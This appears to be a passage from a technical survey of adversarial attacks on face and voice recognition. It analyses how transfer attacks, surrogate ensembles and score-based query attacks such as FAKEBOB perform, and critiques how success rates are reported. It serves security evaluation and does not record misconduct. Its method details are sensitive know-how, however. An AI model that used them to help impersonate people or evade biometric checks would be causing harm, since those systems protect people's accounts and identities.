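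A white-box attacker follows the target's gradient, whereas a transfer attacker has to follow the surrogate's. Let $g_t$ be the target's gradient and $g_s$ the surrogate's, and suppose the budget limits the overall length of the alteration to *ε*. To a first approximation, the white-box attacker can shift the target's distance by up to $\varepsilon\lVert g_t\rVert$. An alteration computed on the surrogate shifts it by

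$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert}=R\,\varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert,\qquad R=\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

*R* is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. At *R* = 1 the attacker loses nothing by using the surrogate, at *R* = 0.2 the alteration has a fifth of the effect, and at *R* = 0 it has no useful effect. Two accurate networks can have quite different gradients, because training rewards correct answers on real photographs and does little to constrain how a network reacts to faint patterns that no photograph contains.

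*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls *R* the gradient alignment and tests it on classifiers of handwritten digits. The better aligned two classifiers' gradients were, the more similar the alterations computed on them were. Alignment is only a relative measure, however, because the shift also depends on $\lVert g_t\rVert$, so a target that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to fool from any surrogate.

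Whether this partial loss makes an attack fail depends on the threshold. Suppose an impersonator starts at a similarity of 0.05 and needs 0.30, and the best white-box alteration would add 0.80. With *R* = 0.5 he reaches 0.45 and is accepted, but with *R* = 0.25 he reaches only 0.25 and is rejected. If an attack barely crosses the surrogate's threshold, even a small loss can make it fail on the target.

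For example, in *AdvFaceGAN*, Huang (2025) prepared three standard impersonation attacks (FGSM, C&W and MI-FGSM) on the face network ArcFace and tried them on three other networks, using 10 source faces and 100 target faces. FGSM and C&W appeared in the previous section. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM in which each step also follows a running average of earlier gradients, called momentum.

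| Attack | ArcFace (surrogate) | MobileFace | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 80.2% |
| C&W | 100% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

MI-FGSM and C&W appear equally effective on the surrogate, but C&W searches for the smallest alteration that works. It changed the pixels by about 1 brightness level (root mean square), whereas MI-FGSM changed them by about 6. Huang set C&W to aim for 1.5 times the surrogate's threshold to help it transfer, but on MobileFace its altered faces averaged only 11.7% similarity to the target, below the threshold of 21.1%.

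This is also why transfer studies allow larger budgets than white-box attacks need. By the approximation above, a typical impersonation attack with the budget Yang and colleagues chose for their transfer tests could lose about four fifths of its effect and still succeed.

### Varying one piece of knowledge at a time

*FACESEC*, the testing framework by Tong and colleagues, separates a transfer attacker's knowledge of the target's architecture from knowledge of its training data. Its main experiment tested dodging in closed-set identification on five networks, each trained to name 100 people from 150 photographs per person. It used one test photograph of each person.

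Tong and colleagues altered the pictures digitally in four ways. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack, could change every pixel of the picture, but by no more than 8 levels. The other three attacks could change pixels by any amount, but only within spectacle frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask carrying a coarse grid of colours.

An attacker without the architecture used an ensemble of the other four networks as his surrogate, so the alteration had to fool all four together. An attacker without the training data trained his surrogate on other photographs. One who had both attacked the target directly. The four figures in each cell are the success rates, in per cent, with neither piece of knowledge, with the training data only, with the architecture only, and with both:

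| Target | Whole image (PGD) | Spectacle frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40 / 51 / 93 / 94 | 23 / 28 / 70 / 99 | 5 / 6 / 47 / 98 | 26 / 32 / 63 / 100 |
| FaceNet | 83 / 83 / 100 / 100 | 13 / 16 / 90 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 92 / 100 | 30 / 42 / 83 / 100 |
| ArcFace18 | 87 / 92 / 97 / 100 | 6 / 6 / 44 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 37 / 100 | 27 / 33 / 71 / 100 |
| ArcFace50 | 87 / 90 / 81 / 99 | 9 / 12 / 44 / 99 | 0 / 1 / 14 / 94 | 29 / 36 / 67 / 99 |
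| ArcFace101 | 81 / 78 / 86 / 96 | 3 / 3 / 26 / 98 | 4 / 4 / 8 / 95 | 26 / 36 / 54 / 99 |

Averaged over the 20 combinations of target and alteration, the rates are 29%, 33%, 63% and 98.5%. Knowing the training data adds about 4 percentage points, while knowing the architecture adds about 34. The most extreme case is FaceNet with stickers, where knowing the training data made no difference but knowing the architecture raised the rate from 1% to 92%.

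An attack's white-box success rate is a poor guide to how well it transfers to a different model. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, every type of alteration succeeded at least 94% of the time on every network tested. When the attacker had no knowledge of it, changes to the whole image still succeeded 76% of the time on average, but stickers succeeded only 2% of the time.

Impersonation, in which each attacker had to pass as one particular person among the 100, transferred much less well than dodging. For whole-image changes, the average white-box rate was 97%, almost the same as for dodging, but the zero-knowledge rate was only 16%. With frames, stickers or masks, the zero-knowledge rate never exceeded 2%. This may be because dodging succeeds if the target network identifies the attacker as any of the 99 other people, so an alteration that pushes the network in a slightly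 wrong direction can still work, whereas impersonation requires a match with the chosen person.

### What else changed between the columns

Two success rates in the table fall when the attacker knows more, even though extra knowledge cannot lower the success rate of the best possible attack. Whole-image attacks on ArcFace50 succeeded 87% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge and 81% when the attacker knew the architecture. On ArcFace101, their success rate fell from 81% to 78% when the attacker had the training data.

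For ArcFace50, the likely reason is that Tong and colleagues changed the number of surrogates along with the attacker's knowledge. An attacker without the architecture had an ensemble of four, while one with it had a single surrogate. An additional test shows how much this matters for whole-image attacks:

| Target | Best single surrogate, training data known | Ensemble of four, training data known | Single surrogate, architecture known |
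|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 16% | 51% | 93% |
| FaceNet | 52% | 83% | 100% |
| ArcFace18 | 51% | 92% | 97% |
| ArcFace50 | 55% | 90% | 81% |
| ArcFace101 | 39% | 78% | 86% |

The ensemble raised the success rate by 31 to 41 percentage points. With single surrogates, the average success rate was 91% for attackers who knew the architecture and 43% for those who knew the training data. The 43% is inflated because it uses whichever of four surrogates worked best against each target. The main table therefore understates the value of knowing the architecture for whole-image attacks. Its figures for sticker attacks are hardly affected, because ensembles made little difference to them.

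The two falls may also be due to chance. With 100 faces, a measured rate of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, and for a rate of 81% the interval is about 72% to 87%. A difference of 6 points could easily disappear with other faces. The jump from 1% to 92% for stickers is too large to disappear this way, since the intervals are roughly 0.2% to 5% and 85% to 96%. These intervals cover only the choice of faces, and training a new surrogate might also change the results for all 100 faces at once.

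The "zero knowledge" attacker also knew more than the name suggests. In the closed-set tests, he knew exactly who was enrolled and trained his surrogates on other photographs of the same 100 people.

The architecture-only attacker may have had an even larger advantage. Tong and colleagues built their closed-set systems from published face networks, adding a layer for the 100 people and training the networks further. If the surrogate and the target started from the same published network, the attacker also knew the weights the target started from.

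Their one-to-one tests are less open to this objection because they trained a second FaceNet on different photographs. Whole-image attacks prepared on it fooled the original FaceNet 94% of the time, compared with around 50% between ArcFace networks that shared training data but differed in depth. This supports the claim that architecture matters more. However, stickers transferred poorly in both cases, and masks transferred about equally well in both. Shared starting weights may therefore explain much of the jump from 1% to 92% for stickers.

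### Are open-set systems more vulnerable?

Tong and colleagues also conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. As noted earlier, their open-set tests are authentication at a strict threshold. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The zero-knowledge dodging rates for two of the networks are as follows:

| Alteration | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, authentication | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, authentication |
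|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Spectacle frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The rates for frames, stickers and masks support the conclusion, but whole-image attacks show the reverse for both networks. The two tests also define success differently. A strict threshold helps a dodger only in authentication, so a looser one would have lowered the authentication rates and left the closed-set rates unchanged. The photographs and the surrogates' training data also differed between the tests.

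A white-box test in which 20 faces had to share one pattern gives the conclusion wider support. Authentication had the higher dodging rate in 18 of 20 comparisons that used the same network and alteration for both tasks. But because the test compared the same two tasks, it shows only that authentication was usually easier to attack at this threshold, not that the networks themselves were weaker.

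### Attacks prepared on several surrogates

Recent attacks use ensembles routinely. In *ADV-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian attack each of four networks with faces prepared on the other three. For each pair of source and target faces, they adjust a small add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion over 65 steps. Part of what the steps minimise is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{id}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\;\tau_k+\Delta-s_k\bigr)$$

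where *K* is the number of surrogates, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the altered face's similarity to the target according to surrogate *k*, and *τ<sub>k</sub>* is that surrogate's threshold. The expression reaches zero only when the face beats every surrogate's threshold by the margin Δ. The margin gives the attack something to lose when it moves to an unseen network.

The average success rate of 85.90% combines very different results. The table also shows DiffAIM, the next-best method on average:

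| Target | *ADV-TGD*, FFHQ | *ADV-TGD*, CelebA-HQ | DiffAIM, FFHQ | DiffAIM, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 88.80% | 90.60% | 82.20% | 80.56% |
| IRSE50 | 94.60% | 94.80% | 91.04% | 90.37% |
| MobileFace | 95.40% | 96.20% | 94.21% | 93.10% |
| FaceNet | 63.40% | 63.40% | 68.21% | 64.14% |

*ADV-TGD* averages 93.4% on the three other networks but only 63.4% on FaceNet, where DiffAIM does better. An operator who uses FaceNet would learn little from the overall average or the ranking based on it.

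One plausible reason is that none of the surrogates is closely related to FaceNet. IR152 and IRSE50 are both residual networks from the same family, so when one is the target, the other is among the surrogates used to prepare the attack. But in the closed-set tests by Tong and colleagues, zero-knowledge whole-image attacks dodged FaceNet 83% of the time, about as often as they dodged the ArcFace networks. How well a network resists transferred attacks depends on the surrogates, the task and the attacker's goal as well as on the network.

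The attacker in *ADV-TGD* has two further advantages. He has, in effect, the victim's enrolled photograph, as does the black-box attacker in *RobFR*, and he has no fixed limit on how much he may change each pixel. The published image quality corresponds to a root-mean-square change of roughly 10 levels, concentrated on the face.

Huang's experiments suggest that the variety of surrogates matters more than their number. His method trains an image generator against a set of surrogates, and he tested four sets with MobileFace as the target. With one surrogate, a version of FaceNet, the success rate was 69.5%. Adding three networks trained with different loss functions (the formulas that training minimises) raised it to 91.4%. Adding two more with new architectures raised it to only 91.8%. Adding a final pair gave 89.1% after the same amount of training, though with a smaller alteration, and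 92.3% after more training.

Some of the large first gain may come from the added networks' resemblance to the target. One of the three was trained with the same loss function as MobileFace. In the full ensemble of eight, all three unseen targets had been trained with the same loss function as at least one surrogate.

### The same network behind a different face detector

Even an exact copy of the network can be an imperfect substitute, because the target system may crop faces differently. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, kept the network constant and varied the preprocessing. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people so that an ArcFace system would no longer match them with an ordinary photograph of the same person. The altered photographs were in the gallery and the ordinary one was the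 new sample, as when someone protects pictures before posting them online.

The table shows the results for LowKey, one of three attacks in the study, with four of the seven face detectors. Each row gives the detector that the attack assumed, and each column gives the one that the recognition system used:

| Attack prepared with | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses Centerface |
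|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% |

The attack always succeeded when the attacker used the same detector as the system, but with a different detector the success rate fell to as low as 22%, even though the attacker had the network's exact weights. How the system resized the picture mattered much less.

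The loss depends on which system is the substitute and which is the target. Attacks prepared with Centerface succeeded 22% of the time against OpenCV, but attacks prepared with OpenCV succeeded 92% of the time against Centerface. Part of the reason may be the thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each system at a false acceptance rate of 5%. LowKey prepared with MTCNN left an average similarity between the altered and original pictures of 0.56 in the Dlib system and 0.39 in the OpenCV system. It lowered similarity more in OpenCV, yet it succeeded 96% of the time against Dlib and 66% against OpenCV. The Dlib system presumably had a higher similarity threshold, which makes dodging easier. It may also have failed to match more unaltered photographs.

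Altering a picture can also move the box that the detector draws. These figures leave out that effect because Croft and colleagues kept the box from the original picture in their main tests. When they ran the same detector again on pictures altered by LowKey, the average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, so the attack weakened even though the attacker had chosen the right detector and network.

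An attacker can prepare for several detectors at once. Preparing LowKey with a mixture of crops and resizing methods raised its success rate against the OpenCV system from 66% to 90%. But Croft and colleagues took the detectors for this mixture from the same software library that supplied the targets' detectors, so the attack was often prepared using the target's own detector. The improvement could be smaller against a detector that was not in the mixture.

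### Tests on commercial services

Commercial services hide the network, the training data and the preprocessing. Ahmadieh and Karimian submitted 100 pairs of faces from each collection to Face++, a commercial face comparison service, but reported only the distribution of its confidence scores. Calculating a success rate from that distribution would also require a threshold.

Huang did apply thresholds, using those that three services recommend for false acceptance rates of 0.01% and 0.1%. In each cell, the success rate at the stricter threshold comes first:

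| Attack | Aliyun | Tencent | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0% / 0.2% | 1.7% / 6.1% | 2.7% / 9.2% |
| FGSM | 5.0% / 25.2% | 21.1% / 40.2% | 27.4% / 46.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 36.7% / 72.3% | 51.2% / 67.3% | 67.2% / 77.5% |
| SiblingAttack | 82.0% / 94.7% | 85.2% / 92.7% | 92.0% / 96.1% |
| *AdvFaceGAN* | 79.3% / 93.5% | 76.5% / 88.2% | 89.8% / 95.3% |

MI-FGSM succeeded in 80.2% to 97.6% of attempts on the three research networks, but in at most 77.5% on the commercial services. At the stricter threshold, it succeeded in just over a third of attempts on Aliyun. A high transfer rate between research networks therefore does not guarantee a similar rate against a commercial service. The success rates of the more elaborate attacks fell less, so the table does not support treating commercial secrecy as a defence.

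MI-FGSM succeeded less often against Aliyun than against Tencent at the stricter threshold, but more often at the looser one. SiblingAttack had the highest success rates in most cases, but it also changed the pixels by about 14 levels (root mean square), more than twice as much as AdvFaceGAN. This larger change may partly explain its higher success rates.

### What a transfer rate averages over

A white-box rate for one attack and one target is an average over attempts. A published transfer rate is often also an average over surrogates *s* and targets *t*:

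$$\overline{\text{ASR}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(s,t)\in P}\text{ASR}(s,t)$$

where *P* is the set of pairs tested. This describes an attacker who picks a surrogate at random and meets a target at random. The operator of a particular system *t* needs to know how it fares against a well-chosen surrogate, which is closer to the maximum of ASR(*s*, *t*) over *s*.

LowKey's success rate depends on both the detector the attacker prepares with and the detector the target system uses. The average over all 42 combinations of mismatched detectors is 78%, which overstates the risk to the OpenCV system, where the average is 44%. But an attacker who prepared with YOLO reached 67% against that system, so the 44% average understates what a well-prepared attacker could do.

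*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports the same problem on a much larger scale, though for software that distinguishes real from synthetic media rather than software that recognises people. It tested each attack on 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, drawn from 60 detectors. Transfer increased when the two shared a backbone (the main part of the network) or training data, and which of these mattered most depended on the attack. A detector with a low attack success rate from one surrogate, or a low average over many, could still be vulnerable to attacks prepared on another.

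Researchers can also choose a surrogate using information that an attacker would not have. Tong and colleagues chose their best single surrogates by the results on the target itself, which an attacker with no access to the target's answers could not see. Huang prepared the standard attacks for the commercial tests on ArcFace because it had worked best against the research networks, and a real attacker could do the same without querying the commercial services. The choice can affect the success rate considerably. When Huang switched the surrogate from ArcFace to FaceNet, MI-FGSM's success rate against CosFace fell from 80.2% to 69.5%.

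The measured success rate also depends on which attempts are tested. Huang's 1,000 pairs contain only 10 source faces, so a few unusual people can move the rate, as with the five targets in *ADV-TGD*. Some studies also filter their samples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which concerns general image classifiers and related systems, uses only samples that every surrogate and target handled correctly before the attack. This filter removes errors the target would have made anyway, but also the borderline cases in which an attack might succeed most easily.

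Not every success in a black-box test comes from transfer. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the organisers used an ArcFace surrogate to attack four systems that the competitors had designed to resist attacks. Against the winning system, two dodging attacks based on the surrogate's gradients succeeded 14% and 41% of the time. Drawing a grid of black lines over the face succeeded 71% of the time, and crudely corrupting the pixel values succeeded 82% of the time. Neither of these last two attacks needs a surrogate, so an average that included them would be a poor measure of transfer.

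For impersonation, one of the gradient-based attacks succeeded 6%, 11%, 11% and 47% of the time against the four systems. Without an attack, the systems' equal error rates were 4%, 13%, 13% and 39%, respectively. If the thresholds were near the equal-error point, chance matches could account for most of these successes.

When the surrogate resembles the target, a "black-box" figure overstates the attacker's success, because he benefits from knowledge that the label implies he lacks. The two may share starting weights, a loss function, a face detector, people in the training data or the photograph of the victim. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that choosing a suitable surrogate can by itself produce high transfer rates under a permissive test, and warns that such tests can overestimate how well an attack transfers in general.

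Whether the figure is too high for a particular system depends on how that system was built. If a company trained an unusual network on its own photographs, a surrogate from the same public library as the test targets poorly represents what its attackers can obtain. If the company downloaded a popular network and added a standard face detector, an attacker may well guess both, so the rate for a closely matched surrogate is more relevant.

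## How much can an attacker gain from the system's answers alone?

In the oracle-only setting, unlike the transfer setting, the attacker can use the target's answers to prepare his final sample. His success depends on how detailed those answers are and how many he can collect.

### Scores, confidence levels and decisions

Some systems return a similarity score with every answer, and others return only a decision. A few return something in between. Microsoft's Azure, for example, gave Chen and colleagues a decision and one of three confidence levels, so they used a transfer attack.

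Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and an impersonator makes a change that raises his score from 0.30 to 0.32. Whether he learns that the change helped depends on the kind of answer:

| Answer | Possible answers | Most information per answer | What he learns from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to four decimal places | about 10,000 | 13.3 bits | It helped a little |
| Rejection, or acceptance at one of three confidence levels | 4 | 2 bits | Nothing, since the system rejects both samples |
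| Accept or reject | 2 | 1 bit | Nothing, since the system rejects both samples |

The information column gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is the most information, in bits, that one answer can carry. The attacker learns much less from an answer he could have predicted. If a system accepts only one sample in a thousand, a decision carries about 0.011 bits on average, so he needs almost 90 decisions to gain one bit. Decisions become informative only near the threshold, where a small change to the sample can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

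An identification query can reveal more than an authentication query. In the open-set identification systems that Chen and colleagues attacked, every query returned a score for each of the five enrolled speakers, whereas an authentication query returns only one.

An attacker may be able to get the score even if the system shows the user only the decision. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, points out that a server may send the score along with the decision. If the comparison takes place on a phone that the attacker controls, he may be able to read the score there.

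### Success as a function of the query budget

An attacker with unlimited queries can keep going until something works, so a success rate in this setting means little without a query budget. Let *q<sub>k</sub>* be the number of queries that attempt *k* needs, or infinity if it never succeeds. The success rate at a budget of *Q* queries is then

$$\text{ASR}(Q)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[q_k\le Q]$$

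This has the same form as the earlier curve of success against perturbation budget. If an attack is also limited in how much it can alter the sample, its success rate depends on both budgets.

Many papers report a single success rate and the average number of queries. If that average covers only successful attempts, it can be badly misleading because it leaves out the queries used in failed ones. Hwang and colleagues tested several attacks on a speaker recognition network called Titanet-L. At a strict threshold, one attack succeeded in 37% of attempts and used an average of 18,800 queries per success. Another succeeded in only 6% of attempts but used an average of 1,300. The second average may be lower because that attack succeeded only against the easiest victims. The first attack was limited to 50,000 queries per attempt. If every failed attempt reached that limit, the attack used about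 104,000 queries for each success, including those from failed attempts.

### FAKEBOB

FAKEBOB, by Chen and colleagues, is the early reference result for score-based attacks on voice biometrics. The attacker received the system's decision and scores, and could submit up to 50,000 queries and change each point of a recording's waveform by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The main targets were two kinds of system from the open-source toolkit Kaldi, called ivector and GMM, which rely on statistical models of the voice instead of deep neural networks. Chen and colleagues planned about 100 targeted attacks on each kind of system in each task:

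| Task | System | False acceptance rate | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | ivector | – | 99% | 6,200 |
| Closed-set identification | GMM | – | 99% | 2,000 |
| Authentication | ivector | 11.0% | 99% | 4,200 |
| Authentication | GMM | 10.4% | 99% | 1,950 |
| Open-set identification | ivector | 7.9% | 99% | 4,300 |
| Open-set identification | GMM | 11.2% | 99% | 1,900 |

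The success rates were all the same, but attacks on the ivector systems took more than twice as many queries as attacks on the GMM systems. Whether the source and target speakers were of the same sex mattered even more. In open-set identification with the ivector system, an attack took 1,600 queries on average when they were and 7,000 when they were not, with success rates of 98% and 100% respectively.

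At these thresholds, the systems falsely accepted roughly one in ten unaltered voices from outsiders, which is far too many for a bank. A low threshold also makes the attack easier, because the attacker doesn't have to raise the score as much. Chen and colleagues report that the results changed little when they set the threshold at the equal error rate instead, but that setting is still far from strict.

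Chen and colleagues' test of Talentedsoft, a commercial service, is more convincing on this point. The service's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 0.15%. They enrolled five speakers for authentication and attacked each with recordings of 20 other people. All the attacks succeeded, with an average of about 2,500 queries. They took fewer queries than attacks on the ivector authentication systems, even though the service's false acceptance rate was about 70 times lower. However, the recordings were in a different language and came from a different collection, so the two query counts do not show which system was inherently weaker.

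The attacker did not know the thresholds and had to estimate them from the system's answers. For the open-set ivector system, this took 628 seconds, while an attack took 2,277 seconds on average. The estimate was 1.47, slightly above the true threshold of 1.45, which is a safe error because the attacker needs to exceed the threshold. The attacker can reuse the estimate against every person enrolled in the system, so the estimation time per victim falls with each additional victim.

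### The same voices on other systems

Chen and colleagues also tested transfer attacks. They prepared altered voices on one GMM and one ivector system, then submitted them to other systems without using those systems' answers. For these tests they raised the limit on the alteration 25-fold, from 0.002 to 0.05, and aimed to exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

In open-set identification, 11 of the 18 combinations of source and target systems gave a targeted success rate between 34% and 68%. Five reached 100%, all between ivector systems that differed in a single parameter. The other two gave 72.5% and 5%. The 5% came from voices prepared on the ivector system and tried on the GMM system; in the opposite direction, the rate was 62%.

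The larger alteration was much more audible. With the limit of 0.002, the added noise had about 1/1,400 of the power of the speech, compared with about a sixth in the transfer tests for open-set identification. An attacker who could read the scores succeeded more often than most transfer attackers while changing the recording far less.

The 0.05 limit also applied when Chen and colleagues played altered voices through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a phone one metre away. Against the ivector systems, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in open-set identification, 80% in closed-set identification and 76% in authentication. The open-set rate fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four metres and 10% at eight metres. Kamel and colleagues also conclude that altered recordings often fail when played aloud. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had collected the system's answers digitally.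 If he had to send every query through a loudspeaker and a microphone, each would take longer and room noise would make the scores less reliable, so he might need many more queries.

### Fifty scores and no recording of the victim

Hwang and colleagues greatly reduced the number of queries. Their attacker has no recording of the victim and sees only the score of each submitted voice against the victim's stored reference, but has his own speaker recognition network and a speech synthesiser trained to work with it. He uses the scores to estimate the victim's features, then generates a new voice from the estimate instead of altering an existing recording.

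The attack has two versions. In one, the attacker submits a fixed set of 50 recordings and then generates a single voice. In the other, each round of queries depends on the answers to the previous round. The researchers tested both on five authentication systems, four of which shared no training data with the attacker's network.

They used two thresholds for each system. One was at the equal error rate. The other minimised a cost that assumes only one claim in a hundred is genuine, which makes it much stricter about false acceptances. The printed formula for this cost swaps its two weights, but the thresholds they used are the stricter kind. If the reported costs are in the usual normalised form, they imply a false acceptance rate of at most about 0.14% at the stricter threshold.

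| System | Equal error rate | 50 fixed queries: success at equal-error threshold | 50 fixed queries: success at strict threshold | Adaptive version: average queries at each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redim-S | 1.54% | 91.65% | 59.83% | 200 / 500 |
| Redim-M | 1.31% | 85.47% | 44.33% | 300 / 600 |
| SimAMResNet34 | 1.16% | 76.23% | 34.54% | 400 / 900 |
| SimAMResNet100 | 0.76% | 62.23% | 19.86% | 500 / 1,000 |
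| Titanet-L | 0.82% | 68.46% | 17.03% | 300 / 800 |

The adaptive version succeeded in every attempt at both thresholds, so the systems differed only in how many queries it needed. With 50 fixed queries, the average success rate was 77% at the equal-error threshold and 35% at the strict one. At the equal-error threshold, this attack succeeded less often against more accurate systems. Five systems are too few to establish a general rule, and the order of the last two reverses at the strict threshold.

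The headline success rate of 91.65% is therefore the best result for the weakest system at the looser threshold. Against two systems for Chinese speakers, the 50-query attack succeeded 71% and 88% of the time at the equal-error threshold but only 4% and 17% at the strict one. The English test recordings also came from only 40 people, so the rates may differ in a larger population.

The attacker's success also depended on his speech synthesiser. When Hwang and colleagues gave the same 50 scores to an attacker with an ordinary synthesiser, YourTTS, his success rate against Redim-S at the equal-error threshold was 16% instead of 92%. He could estimate the victim's features about as well, but YourTTS did not reproduce them accurately.

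### Comparing the query counts

Hwang and colleagues also ran FAKEBOB against the five systems, with 50 attempts on each at the equal-error threshold. It succeeded 29 to 43 times per system and used about 11,600 to 14,200 queries. Their own attack, apparently in its 50-query version, succeeded 36 to 46 times per system. Over all 250 attempts, the success rates were fairly close, at 72% for FAKEBOB and 80% for their attack, but FAKEBOB needed more than 200 times as many queries.

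FAKEBOB appears to need more queries on these newer systems. Hwang and colleagues write in their overview that it needs at least 10,000, which fits their own tests but not the original authentication results of 1,950 and 4,200. A reader who relied on that figure would overestimate how much of the reduction in queries came from the new method.

The two attacks also solve different problems. FAKEBOB has to stay within 0.002 of an existing recording, whereas a synthesised voice has no such limit. To make a fairer comparison, Hwang and colleagues tested an attack that searches for a waveform directly, as FAKEBOB does, but without any limit on the alteration. Like their adaptive attack, it always succeeded:

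| Adaptive attack | Equal-error threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search for a waveform | 100%, 6,300 queries | 100%, 13,600 queries |
| Search with YourTTS | 97%, 4,400 queries | 72.6%, 11,000 queries |
| Search with the specially trained synthesiser | 100%, 300 queries | 100%, 800 queries |

The counts are averages over successful attempts. The specially trained synthesiser reduced them by a factor of about 20. Three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 48,000 numbers, and an attacker who searches all of them needs many answers to find which changes help. A synthesiser has far fewer inputs to search. But searching fewer inputs does not always help much, as the YourTTS results show, because small changes to that synthesiser's inputs do not reliably bring the voice closer to the victim's.

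Hwang and colleagues expect similar results on commercial voice services but did not test any, because providers restricted such research and refused them permission. They also left out liveness checks, so their attack success rates measure only the voice comparison.

### A hundred faces chosen in advance

Researchers had already developed attacks with fixed queries for face recognition. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts with a photograph of the target person and generates a different-looking face that a system will match with it. The attacker has the system compare the photograph with 100 faces chosen in advance and uses the scores to generate the new face. The paper calls this a "single" query of 100 images, but a service that charges or limits by comparison would count 100 queries.

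A success required the new face to match the target and also to show a chosen attribute that the target lacked, such as the other sex. The researchers tested the method on Amazon's face comparison service, with and without access to its scores. They used the service's default threshold of 0.8 and the threshold of 0.99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement:

| Chosen attribute | 0.8, no queries | 0.8, 100 queries | 0.99, no queries | 0.99, 100 queries |
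|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23.8% | 94.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Female | 33.2% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| White | 62.8% | 98.2% | 6.6% | 41.0% |
| Black | 22.2% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 40.8% |
| Asian | 35.6% | 98.8% | 1.8% | 24.6% |

The scores raised the average success rate from 36% to 96% at the default threshold and from 3% to 26% at the strict one.

The 100 queries leave out a one-off preparation, in which the attacker compares the 100 chosen faces with one another on the target system. By the paper's count this takes 100², or 10,000, comparisons. For *V* victims, the average cost is therefore

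$$100+\frac{10{,}000}{V}$$

comparisons per victim, which is 10,100 for one victim and 200 for a hundred. The preparation made a considerable difference. In the main tests on Amazon's service, which used two different models to turn features back into faces, success rates at the default threshold ranged from 24% to 72% without it and from 67% to 94% with it.

### Why a hundred scores can be enough

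With cosine similarity, each score measures how far the victim's feature vector points in one known direction. If the vector has *d* numbers and the attacker has measured *Q* independent directions, he knows part of the vector. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a vector pointing in a random direction, the squared cosine between that part and the whole is *Q*/*d* on average. The typical similarity is therefore about

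$$\sqrt{Q/d}$$

For a vector of 512 numbers, 50 scores give a similarity of about 0.31 and 100 scores give about 0.44. To reach a threshold *θ*, the attacker needs roughly *dθ*² scores, which is 60 for a threshold of 0.34 and 128 for a threshold of 0.50. The estimate assumes exact scores and a perfect way of turning features back into a face, so a real attack would normally do worse.

Real faces, however, are easier to estimate than random vectors because they do not fill the feature space evenly. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 100 scores reveal under ideal conditions, where the attacker has the target's own network, a well-chosen set of queries and perfect reconstruction. The average similarity was 0.64, and more than 97% of the results passed a threshold with an FMR of one in a million. An earlier 100-query attack without any of these advantages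 averaged 0.33 and passed about 0.2% of the time. The scores contained enough information to pass a very strict threshold, but the earlier attack left much of it unused.

*Breaking High Confidence* presents a more efficient attack. With 100 score queries per victim and no knowledge of the target network or the victim's appearance, it succeeded 92.8% of the time against Amazon's service at the 0.99 threshold, using photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Against open-source systems with an FMR of one in a million, it succeeded between 32.63% and 89.27% of the time. The 2025 method had reached at most 5.95% on the same photo collection and at the same Amazon threshold, though it also had to produce the chosen attribute.

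Earlier score-based attacks on faces used 50,000, 20,000 and 4,000 queries, according to the paper's overview. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) presents a recent attack that still needs about 40,000 queries per face, and acknowledges that this can be impractical where a system limits the rate of queries. The three attacks that use 50 or 100 fixed queries come from overlapping teams at Hanyang University in Seoul, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

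### How answers can make up for an imperfect surrogate

FAKEBOB's score-based attacker had no copy or imitation of the target, yet he usually did better than the transfer attacker, who had a complete surrogate. The earlier rule that extra knowledge cannot lower the best success rate cannot be used to rank these two, because each knows something the other does not. The transfer attacker knows exactly how his surrogate reacts to every change but not where the target reacts differently, while the score-based attacker can see whether a change worked on the target and adjust the next one.

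The methods that use 50 or 100 queries rely mostly on a surrogate, the attacker's own network, and use the target's scores to fill in what the surrogate cannot supply. The attacker is "oracle-only" in the sense that he sees nothing inside the target, but he would need far more queries without the surrogate.

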